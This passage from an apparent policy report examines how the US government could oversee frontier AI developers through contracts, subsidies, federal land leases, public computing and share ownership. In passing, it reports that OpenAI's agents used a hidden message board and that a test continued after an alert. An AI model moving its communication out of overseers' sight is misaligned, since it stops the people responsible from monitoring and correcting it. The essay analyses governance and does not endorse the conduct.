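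This dependence weakens purchasing as a form of oversight. An agency that needs a model for its operations will find it hard to drop the supplier over poor safety practices. The agency also wants the model to follow its instructions, so it may push for fewer restrictions, as the Defense Department did here. The former officials warned that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation.

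Purchasing also gives the government only limited oversight of developers. A contract could require a developer to secure its test environments or report incidents, even for models it never sells, but the Pentagon dispute was only about how the government could use Claude. An "all lawful uses" clause would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

The government could oversee AI developers better as a customer if it could switch between several suppliers and if the officials who judged safety did not also need the model. Congress could require safety terms in every large AI contract and have a civilian agency check compliance. These terms would still not apply to developers that sold nothing to the government.

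## Public money, land and computing power for AI

A developer that sells nothing to the government may still want public money, land or electricity, and officials can attach conditions to all three. The government can also pay for computers that universities and agencies use to study AI models or build their own. Most support so far has helped private companies build.

### Chip subsidies and tax credits

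The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States. It also created a 25% tax credit for investment in such factories, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The money goes to chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Micron, so frontier developers benefit only indirectly, from a supply of chips that depends less on Taiwan. The Trump administration later converted Intel's grants into shares.

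Officials choose who gets a grant and can negotiate its terms. A tax credit goes to any company that makes a qualifying investment, so officials can't negotiate conditions for it, and Congress would have to write them into the tax code.

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to support extending the 35% credit to AI data centres, servers and electrical grid equipment. The credit on a $100 billion data centre complex would be worth up to $35 billion, nearly as much as the whole CHIPS Act fund for factories. Congress would have to pass a law to extend the credit.

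### Federal land and faster permits

In April 2025, the Energy Department identified 16 federal sites that could host data centres. It invited companies to build on four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That July, Trump ordered faster environmental reviews for large data centres and removed clean-energy rules, according to RCR Wireless' *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects*.

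Companies have to fund the projects themselves. Leases at Oak Ridge were to be "solely funded by the applicants", according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. At Idaho, the department expected projects to work without direct government funding (Mondaq's *DOE opportunity to lease INL land for AI data centers*).

The most ambitious plan is for Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant. The investment firm Brookfield is to build a 1.8-gigawatt data centre there, and NextEra Energy will build a gas power plant and batteries to run it. Brookfield estimates that 30% of the $100 billion cost will be for construction and the rest for equipment such as chips and servers, according to the Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026). Brookfield was still looking for companies to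 use the data centre when the Energy Department announced the project in July 2026. The government remains responsible for cleaning up the old plant, which it expects to take until 2065 and cost about $17 billion.

Developers need electricity as well as land. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* found that almost none of the sites it examined had enough electricity for a data centre of about one gigawatt, and that supplying it could cost about as much as building the data centre. Even a site the department has promoted may not be developed. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that by August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge and had turned to Kentucky and Ohio.

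Stargate, the best-known American data centre project, got publicity from the government but no federal investment. Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, whose companies planned to invest up to $500 billion over four years. He promised to use emergency declarations to help it get electricity.

Private lenders carry much of Stargate's risk. Banks spent more than six months trying to sell $38 billion of construction debt for its sites in Texas and Wisconsin before selling it at a discount, according to *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub* (Kimani, 2026). Investors did not want so much debt that depended on one tenant. A federal guarantee would have made the debt much easier to sell.

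### The "backstop" dispute of November 2025

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested such a guarantee at a Wall Street Journal event on November 5, 2025. She said a federal "backstop" would lower the cost of borrowing and raise the "loan-to-value", the share of an asset's price that its buyer can borrow (Egypt Independent).

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. Without a guarantee, lenders might provide $6 billion and the owners $4 billion. With one, lenders might provide $8 billion, so the owners need only $2 billion. If the project then fails and the data centre sells for $3 billion, the $7 billion loss falls as follows:

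| | Owners lose | Lenders lose | Taxpayers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a guarantee | $4 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |
| With a full guarantee | $2 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |

The guarantee also gives lenders less reason to ask whether the project makes sense. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), Friar argued for government help partly because the lifespan of AI data centres is uncertain. But that uncertainty is a good reason for taxpayers to be wary, because the chips securing a loan may be nearly worthless before the borrower has repaid it.

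Friar withdrew the suggestion within hours. She said she had meant that the private sector and government should each be "playing their part" in building industrial capacity (Wheeler, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, 2025). Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories and had not formally applied for any.

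Speaking for the White House, David Sacks had already ruled out a federal bailout. On November 7, officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

Neither side had ruled out public support. OpenAI had asked for the wider tax credit nine days before Friar spoke. The credit would cost taxpayers money even if every data centre succeeded, unlike a guarantee, which costs them only when a borrower fails. In July, Trump had also ordered the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for large data centre projects, which could include loan guarantees. On November 18, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to restart a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy.

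Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suspected OpenAI of a "deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government" until officials had to rescue it. Sacks answered that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would replace it, according to Briefly's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. Competitors could probably replace OpenAI's models fairly quickly, but they would not repay its lenders or take over its commitments to build data centres, which exceeded $1 trillion.

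Earlier federal loans provide some evidence for both sides. The Energy Department guaranteed $535 million for the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost nearly all of it. The department also lent Tesla $465 million, which Tesla repaid ahead of schedule in 2013. A government that backs many companies can cover some losses with interest from the successes. But there are too few frontier developers to spread the risk this way, and they tend to buy the same chips and depend on the same demand.

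A guarantee could also weaken safety enforcement. H.R. 9925 would let the commerce secretary order a developer to halt a dangerous model. If that model earned most of the developer's revenue and the government had guaranteed $50 billion of the company's debt, taxpayers might have to repay the debt after a halt, so the secretary would have a financial reason to wait.

### What the government asks for in return

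The grant to TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, shows how detailed conditions can be. In November 2024, the Commerce Department agreed to give TSMC's Arizona subsidiary up to $6.6 billion towards three factories. The CHIPS Act, the department's rules and the agreement with TSMC together impose these main conditions:

- The department pays in stages, as the company meets targets for construction and production.
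- TSMC gives up share buybacks for five years, with some exceptions.
- If the project earns much more than expected, the government gets part of the excess.
- For ten years, TSMC may not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China. The government can recover the whole grant if it does.
- The company may not do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations.
- Building contractors must pay locally prevailing wages, and the company must have a plan for its workers' childcare.

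None of these conditions concerns the safety of AI models, which is reasonable because TSMC doesn't train any. But the government can evidently use a grant to pursue aims that have little to do with making chips. It can also enforce a grant's conditions without a lawsuit, by withholding the next payment.

The government could more naturally attach conditions on model safety to a lease for an AI data centre. On July 20, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a one-gigawatt data centre. *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) gives the terms so far, which require the project to generate its own electricity on site without raising costs for existing utility customers, obtain the usual permits, and pass safety and security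 evaluations. The announcement includes no conditions on the models a tenant might train there.

President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure would have required companies that built on federal land to assess the national security implications of the models developed there. Trump revoked the order that July, before the department had leased any of the land.

A future lease could require a developer to keep its test environments isolated, let CAISI examine models trained on the site, and report any loss of control within 72 hours. These duties could apply even to a model the developer never planned to release. This approach has three difficulties, though.

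The company that signs the lease might not train AI models itself. Amentum is an engineering contractor, and Brookfield will rent its Paducah data centre to others. A safety condition would therefore have to require the leaseholder to include the same duties in its tenants' contracts.

The conditions would also apply only to work connected with the site. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court limited the government's power to control what recipients say outside the programme it funds. A duty to test models trained on federal land should be easier to defend than a duty covering everything the tenant publishes. But a developer could avoid the duty by training its models on private land. OpenAI trains models on private land at Stargate's first site in Abilene, Texas.

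The last difficulty is enforcement. Once a company has spent tens of billions of dollars on a federal site and a region relies on the jobs, few officials would cancel the lease over one late incident report. The threat of smaller penalties, such as higher rent or a daily fine, would be more credible. RAND recommends formal guidelines for such partnerships that settle who bears the risks and who is responsible for security. These are best agreed before construction, when the government can still refuse the project.

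### The National AI Research Resource

Public computing could give researchers some independence from the developers. Even the best-funded universities usually have only a few hundred advanced AI chips, while the largest companies have hundreds of thousands, according to Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025).

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The resource matches researchers with computing time, data and models that federal agencies and companies contribute, rather than owning a giant computer itself. It has supported over 800 projects, according to NSF's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The announcement gives no total for the computing power available.

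In September 2026, the foundation gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR (Bruch, 2026). The money pays for operations and coordination, not for research or new computers (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years. In 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law (MeriTalk, *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*).

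NAIRR's private partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI (Government Executive (2026)). Their contributions let the foundation support far more work than its own budget would allow, but researchers may hesitate to publish damaging findings about a company that supplies their computing time.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department has much more money and much larger computers. In November 2025, Trump ordered it to begin the Genesis Mission, which will connect the national laboratories' data, AI models, supercomputers and automated experiments in one platform. The department awarded $320 million for the platform that December, then offered about $294 million more to teams working on particular scientific problems. Most of this money comes from the department's ordinary budget, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, so the totals overstate how much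 new money the government is spending.

For 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories (Nuclear Engineering International). But it also proposed cutting the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds much of the work, by 13% to about $7.1 billion (FedScoop), though Congress decides both amounts.

The largest planned machine, Solstice at Argonne, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each worked at the speed in the earlier training example, Solstice would perform

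100,000 x 4 x 10^14 = 4 x 10^19 operations a second

and would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 29 days. A national laboratory could then train a model large enough for state and federal frontier rules, though only if scientists in other fields gave up the machine for a month.

Genesis is meant to speed up scientific discovery, which doesn't require the laboratories to check private developers, but their expertise can help officials do so. Since 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration have worked with Anthropic to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear information. A private evaluator would struggle to do this because much of the knowledge needed to judge the answers is classified.

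### CalCompute

California's SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A 14-member group of academics, labour representatives, public interest advocates and technical experts is to design it and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. But this part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack.

According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, the legislature had provided no funding by May 2026, so nobody had appointed the group. A private non-profit, also called CalCompute, has been trying to write the report itself. It asked donors for about $13,700, most of it to rent computing power.

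California's campuses have begun connecting their own computers. In March 2026, their shared network had 1,044 graphics processors, the chips generally used for AI, at more than 20 campuses (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). Even if all of them were as fast as the chips in the training example, they would need about seven and a half years to perform 10^26 operations.

California's community colleges want $21 million from the state to expand this kind of system. They would adapt open models, which give them more control over student data and should cost much less than commercial products. CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the California State University system has contracts with OpenAI worth about $56 million through 2029. A University of California spokesperson told CalMatters that OpenAI's models were more advanced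 than open ones. Even the San Diego campus, which has the most developed public system, still offers commercial models. A public system makes it easier to refuse a bad contract, but it has not removed the need for the companies' products.

### Public budgets against private ones

| Programme | Money | Computing power | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million over five years, for operations | No published total | Becoming permanent after a pilot |
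| Genesis Mission | $320 million awarded, about $294 million more offered | 100,000 chips in the largest planned machine | Under construction |
| CalCompute | None by May | None | Waiting for state money |

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, by the Financial Times' count after their first-quarter results. Spread evenly over the year, this comes to

$725 billion / 8,760 hours = about $83 million an hour.

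At that rate, the four companies would spend NAIRR's five-year operating award in about 25 minutes, and the $1.2 billion requested for national laboratory supercomputers in about 14.5 hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the public programmes, because the companies are building mainly to serve paying customers and NAIRR gets its computing time from others. Even so, no plausible public research budget would let universities keep up with frontier developers.

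Useful safety research can be much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, wanted to know how to stop a model from helping people make biological weapons. In 2025, it and its partners removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained new models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models knew little about the subject and were hard to retrain to learn it. At six operations per parameter per token, training one on about 550 billion tokens takes

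6 x 6.9 x 10^9 x 5.5 x 10^11 = about 2.3 x 10^22 operations.

A thousand chips at the earlier speed could do this in under a day. Outsiders could hardly do the experiment with a commercial model, because they cannot change its training data. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Marketplace that companies might also avoid publishing research that could expose them to regulation or liability, as tobacco companies did.

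Research on small models cannot replace access to the companies' own systems. Researchers using a public cluster could not have discovered that OpenAI's agents were using a hidden message board. Public computing is more useful for training people who understand models but don't work for a developer. CAISI and the new state offices need such people, and so do the independent evaluators whose ties to the industry have caused much dispute.

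The government could get some of this capacity in return for land. At its Idaho site, the Energy Department invited applicants to discuss supplying computing power as part of a lease. If Brookfield set aside 1% of its 1.8-gigawatt data centre at Paducah for public research, researchers would have 18,000 kilowatts. That would run about 9,000 chips, at about 2 kilowatts each including cooling and networking, which is more than eight times as many as California's campus network has.

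## Public ownership, from a five per cent stake to a government-run project

Shares can give officials influence over a company for as long as the government owns them, whereas a grant or a lease gives influence only while the company wants the money or the land. An ordinary share carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote on how to run it, but a contract can separate the two. The Trump administration separated them in opposite ways at two industrial companies in 2025.

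### Intel's shares and US Steel's vetoes

In August 2025, the government agreed to take a stake of about 9.9% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in grants and other awards it had already promised the company. Intel described the holding as passive. The government got no board seat and no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything.

The government's stake in Intel was worth as much as $61 billion before a fall in the share price cut it to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. That still leaves the government with a gain of about $32 billion on paper on its investment, but it learned nothing about Intel that other shareholders did not.

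At US Steel, the government got control without a claim on profits. The Japanese company Nippon Steel needed President Trump's permission to buy US Steel, because a president can block foreign takeovers on national security grounds. In June 2025, he allowed the purchase in return for a "golden share", which lets the president veto particular decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad, or closing certain plants before agreed dates. The government also appoints one director.

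The government can change a company's plans just by threatening a veto. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned that the government would use its golden share.

A golden share in a frontier developer could require the government's consent before the company published a model's weights, moved them abroad or weakened its safety framework. This would give officials more power over safety than a 9.9% stake on Intel's terms, and taxpayers would not have to buy any stock. But a veto works only on decisions that somebody brings to the government. The decision by OpenAI's staff to let a test continue after the alert of June 27, 2026, was operational and would probably never have reached a golden shareholder.

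In the US Steel case, the government also had something to trade for its vetoes. An AI developer has no similar reason to offer them unless it needs official approval, such as for a large foreign investment.

### OpenAI's five per cent

The idea of a public stake in OpenAI came from the company. In early 2025, Sam Altman suggested giving the government shares, according to Raw Story's *Trump 'blindsided' AI companies with bizarre plan to grab ownership stake*, which cites the news site NOTUS. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person familiar with his proposal, it included AI companies jointly donating shares to start a fund.

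In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The company left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's first assets would come from. It suggested that the fund could hold a broad range of long-term investments and pay some of the returns directly to citizens.

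On June 5, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the public, which would become their partner. He added that people would like AI better if they benefited from it, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that supporters in the industry had been discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. In early July, Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) covered reports that OpenAI might give up 5%.

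Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. At that price, a 5% stake works out as follows:

0.05 x $852 billion = $42.6 billion

$42.6 billion / 340 million residents = about $125 each.

Residents could not spend that $125 unless the fund sold its shares. If the fund kept them and OpenAI paid a dividend of 2% of its value each year, each resident would get about $2.50 a year. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking by the autumn, the stake would be worth about $206 a person, and the same dividend would still pay only about $4 a year.

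A stake this small would also give the government little control. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, so 5% of the ordinary votes could not elect one. The government would learn more about OpenAI's safety practices from a contract that gave its testers access than from the stake. The $42.6 billion gift might still be worthwhile for OpenAI's other shareholders if it made the public friendlier to the company or officials less willing to restrict it.

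White House officials disagreed about what to do with any shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump accounts, the new investment accounts for American children, while Lutnick preferred a national investment fund, according to Semafor reporting cited in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

### Senator Sanders's fifty per cent

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), introduced on June 18, 2026, would make the largest AI companies issue new shares to the government until it owned half of each. The bill covers any company with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue, including chipmakers, data centre operators and robotics companies as well as developers whose models took at least 10^25 operations to train. A company with other businesses,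 such as Google's parent Alphabet, would have to separate its AI business, and the government would take half of that.

If a company has 1 billion shares, it issues another billion to the government for free. The existing owners keep their shares, but these now represent half as much of the company.

The tax also applies whenever the company later issues shares. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, half of it owned by the government, and raises $10 billion from new investors. It must give the government as many shares as it sells to the investors. The company is now worth $1.01 trillion, so the government's half rises from $500 billion to $505 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves $495 billion for the earlier private owners, who have in effect paid the government $5 billion to raise $10 billion. Frontier developers raise money often and pay their staff partly in shares,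 which the bill also taxes, so the tax could slow them down considerably.

Sanders estimates that the fund would hold almost $7 trillion and pay out 5% of its value a year:

0.05 x $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion / 340 million = about $1,030 each.

The bill allows Congress to spend this money on direct payments, health care, education and housing. But the fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so the money would have to come from dividends. Because private owners would receive the same dividends on their half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, more than the roughly $630 billion that all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

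Sanders also told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if the market crashed (AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026)). This is true in that the government would pay nothing for the shares, and the bill bars the fund from rescuing failing AI companies. But if Congress came to rely on the fund to pay for health care, it would need to find the money elsewhere after a crash.

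Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the leaders of both chambers of Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they chose could put these aims ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. For example, a director could vote to delay a profitable model because its test environment was insecure.

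With exactly half the votes, the government could block a proposal but could not pass one if every private shareholder voted the other way. In practice, some shareholders would not vote or would side with the government. The effect is less clear at companies with unusual structures, such as Anthropic, where a trust holds special shares that let it elect most of the directors, to protect the company's public mission. The bill would give the government half of every class of shares, presumably including these, and the government and the trust could then block each other's choices.

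The bill bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. This protects customers from a government-run cartel, but it would also make the fund much less useful for safety. Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause because it did not want to stop alone. An owner of half of every developer could have solved that problem by making them all stop together, although a court might forbid this under the bill.

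Here is how the main forms of ownership compare:

| | Claim on profits | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 9.9% | Almost none |
| US Steel | None | Vetoes over listed decisions and one director |
| OpenAI's reported idea | 5% | Unsettled |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes, and directors in proportion |

Critics told The Center Square that Sanders's plan would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad, though the bill includes rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax. TAG24 notes that Norway's national investment fund, which Sanders cites as a model, caps its stake in any listed company at 10%. Sanders's bill had almost no chance of passing in the 2026 Congress and expires when that Congress ends.

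### What Congress would have to approve

The Treasury can accept gifts, so a company could probably donate shares without a new law. But only Congress can authorise spending, so the government would need a new law to send the dividends to citizens or put them into a fund with its own rules.

An agency can buy shares only with money that Congress has provided for a purpose that covers the purchase. The administration could cite the CHIPS Act for its Intel stake. It has no comparable source of money for a stake in OpenAI, and even its existing deals often rest on legal authority untested in court, according to analysts cited by Mint. When the government bought shares in hundreds of banks in 2008, Congress had approved the programme first.

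A compulsory transfer would need a statute and would certainly be challenged in court. Sanders's bill describes its levy as an excise tax on AI activity, probably because the Constitution requires direct taxes on property to be divided among the states by population, which makes them very hard to impose. Shareholders would argue that taking half a company without payment violates the Fifth Amendment.

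Trump has left open the possibility of government stakes in frontier developers but has not acted on it. On September 28, he told TIME that he would not nationalise the companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration had already denied discussing a government stake in Anthropic.

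By late November, the government owned stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It had announced none in OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia was the new candidate for a stake, although Trump said on November 23 that he had worried about legal problems such as insider trading. That worry would be greater with a frontier developer. Officials who test its models before release know things that could move its share price, so the government could hardly trade the shares fairly.

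Democrats in Congress are expected to investigate the existing stakes in 2027. They have asked what stops the government's holdings from influencing its permitting and other regulatory decisions.

### A shareholder that is also the regulator

A government that owns shares in a developer loses money when it restricts that developer. If officials halted OpenAI's best model and the company's value fell by 20%, or about $170 billion, the government would lose $8.5 billion on a 5% stake and $85 billion on a 50% stake.

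Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes the same point about growth, noting that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compared the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. The government might also favour a company it partly owned over competitors, for instance by choosing it for early access or approving its models sooner.

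A small stake would create only a modest financial conflict of interest, because the government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits. For a profitable developer, that tax is worth more to the Treasury than a 5% stake. The political conflict may be larger, because the president can boast about a rising share price. Trump has repeatedly cited the gain on Intel as his own achievement. He also told TIME that the country was "making a lot of money with that industry" while explaining why he opposed regulating it, according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026).

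Trump's policy on chip exports shows how a security decision can become tied to government income. In December 2025, he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. He may have had other reasons for agreeing, but from then on, refusing a sale would cost the Treasury money.

The record at General Motors is less clear. The government took about 61% of the carmaker during its bankruptcy in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, the company began recalling cars for a faulty ignition switch that it eventually linked to 124 deaths. In 2010, while the government was GM's largest owner, federal safety officials had decided not to investigate the cars. But they had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any GM shares, so ownership does not seem to explain their failure.

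The form of the stake affects how much the public would lose if officials halted one model. A fund that gradually sold its OpenAI shares and bought a little of every listed company would lose almost nothing. OpenAI's idea of a diversified fund would allow this. Sanders rules it out because he wants the voting rights that come with the shares, so his plan depends on commissioners putting public safety ahead of a $1,000 payment to every voter, despite intense political pressure.

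### How the Manhattan Project used private companies

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, is a precedent for full government control. The Army ran it under General Leslie Groves, but companies and universities did much of the work. It cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak.

DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the land, the plants and the uranium, decided what to build and controlled who could know about it. The contractors supplied managers, engineers and experience of large industrial projects. Other contractors earned ordinary fees, but DuPont accepted reimbursement of its costs and a fee of $1, partly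 because people had accused it of profiteering from the First World War.

This arrangement outlasted the war. In 1946, Congress gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the plants and of all material that could fuel a bomb, but companies and universities kept running the sites. Most of the national laboratories still work this way.

A government AI project could copy this. The Energy Department would own the data centre and the model weights, and one or more developers would train the models under contract. It would be harder to set up, though. In 1942, no company was selling atomic bombs, so the Army did not have to take over anyone's business. OpenAI and Anthropic already have customers around the world, and buying both at their valuations earlier in 2026 would cost

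$852 billion + $965 billion = about $1.8 trillion,

or roughly twice what the United States spent on its military in 2025. A project could hire their staff and copy their methods for much less, but the private companies would then still exist.

### Two calls for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence before China. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give their supplies the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. Despite the programme's name, the commission did not propose taking over the companies. The recommendation was a few lines long and did not specify who would own the models or who could stop a dangerous training run.

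Congress has not created such a programme. Trump's order on the Genesis Mission compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project, but no developer has to join the mission.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a bolder forecast that June in *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers moving to a secure site. He argued that as models became powerful enough to decide wars, officials would realise that a start-up could not protect the models from Chinese spies, and would refuse to leave a private chief executive in control of them. He thought the project might legally be a joint venture or a set of defence contracts, and that companies would agree to it more or less voluntarily.

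Part of Aschenbrenner's prediction has come true. Officials began treating frontier models as a security matter in 2026, but they responded with a voluntary review, an export order and a voluntary accord rather than a takeover. In December 2026 the government was not close to running a frontier project, though Aschenbrenner's dates had not passed and a serious attack could change minds quickly.

### Control without ownership

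A government can gain much of an owner's control over a company without buying any of it. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis called this "soft nationalization" in a 2024 paper of that name. They thought a complete takeover was unlikely because it would be legally difficult and could damage AI companies' ability to innovate. Instead, they expected the government to add controls as AI became more important to national security.

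Suppose a developer wants to sell its best model to intelligence agencies. The contract requires secure buildings and staff with security clearances, so the developer moves its foreign researchers to other work. The agencies come to depend on the model and ask to approve major changes. Export rules then require permission to serve foreign customers. Each step looks reasonable and the developer agrees to most of them, but by the end officials influence whom it hires, what it builds and who can use it.

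Several of these steps happened separately in 2026, in the limited release of GPT-5.6, the export order against Fable 5 and the Pentagon's contract terms. The Pentagon did not need to own Anthropic for its negotiator, Emil Michael, to demand "any lawful use" of the company's models, and it could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused.

Soft nationalisation avoids much of the cost and disruption of a takeover, but it lacks the same safeguards. A president must get authority from Congress and pay the owners to seize a company, but may not have to do either to control it through contracts, clearances and export letters. Citizens also find it harder to know whom to blame. If a partly controlled developer releases a dangerous model, its executives can say officials reviewed it, and the officials can say the company made the decision.

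Government control is also uneven. It grows where agencies want something, such as military use or limits on foreigners, but none of the steps taken in 2026 gave an official the power to stop OpenAI's internal tests.

### One project or several

The best argument for a single national project is that it could take the time to be careful. Private developers worry that a competitor will overtake them if they pause. A project with no domestic competitor could stop for six months to fix a problem, provided its lead over China was longer than that. An elected government, rather than a few company executives, would also decide how to use the most powerful models.

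Supporters also expect better security. Suppose that five companies each run an independent 10% risk a year of losing the weights of a leading model to a foreign government. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 - 0.9^5 = about 41%.

A single project with the same 10% risk is much safer. But foreign spies would concentrate on it, which could raise the risk. The government could also help all five companies improve their security. If this cut each company's risk to 2%, the combined risk would be

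1 - 0.98^5 = about 10%,

with no need for a merger. Government secrecy is not perfect either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 essay from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively argues against a single project. It says the security case is uncertain, for reasons like those above, and that a single project would end the race among Western developers but could intensify the race with China. Its main objection is that a single project would concentrate too much power. Whoever controlled it would face few practical limits, because no other organisation would have comparable models with which to check it or to offer customers and governments an alternative.

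In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and other customers. A contractor who objected while working on a government project, with government-owned computers and model weights, could only resign, and the public might never hear why. Voters could remove the president, but a president who could use the models to monitor opponents would have an advantage in the election.

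David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, objected to nationalisation on similar grounds. According to Raw Story, he wrote that it would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" and that America would not win if it beat China but ended up with Chinese-style social controls. His argument also applies to soft nationalisation, including parts of the Trump administration's own record.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned in March 2026 that an industry that took people's office jobs and refused to help the military should expect nationalisation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). His forecast is plausible, though Palantir sells to the military and benefits if developers listen.

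Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerous because of how other countries would react. If China believed that the United States was about to build a superintelligence, it would fear permanent domination, or a disaster if the Americans lost control. It would try to stop the project, first by spying and cyberattacks and, if these failed, perhaps by attacking data centres. A site large enough for the project would be easy to see from space.

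Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the same threat can keep the peace. Each country would hold back from a bid for superintelligence because it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This deterrence depends on each side knowing how far the other has got, which is much harder than counting missiles. A country that misjudged a rival's progress might attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

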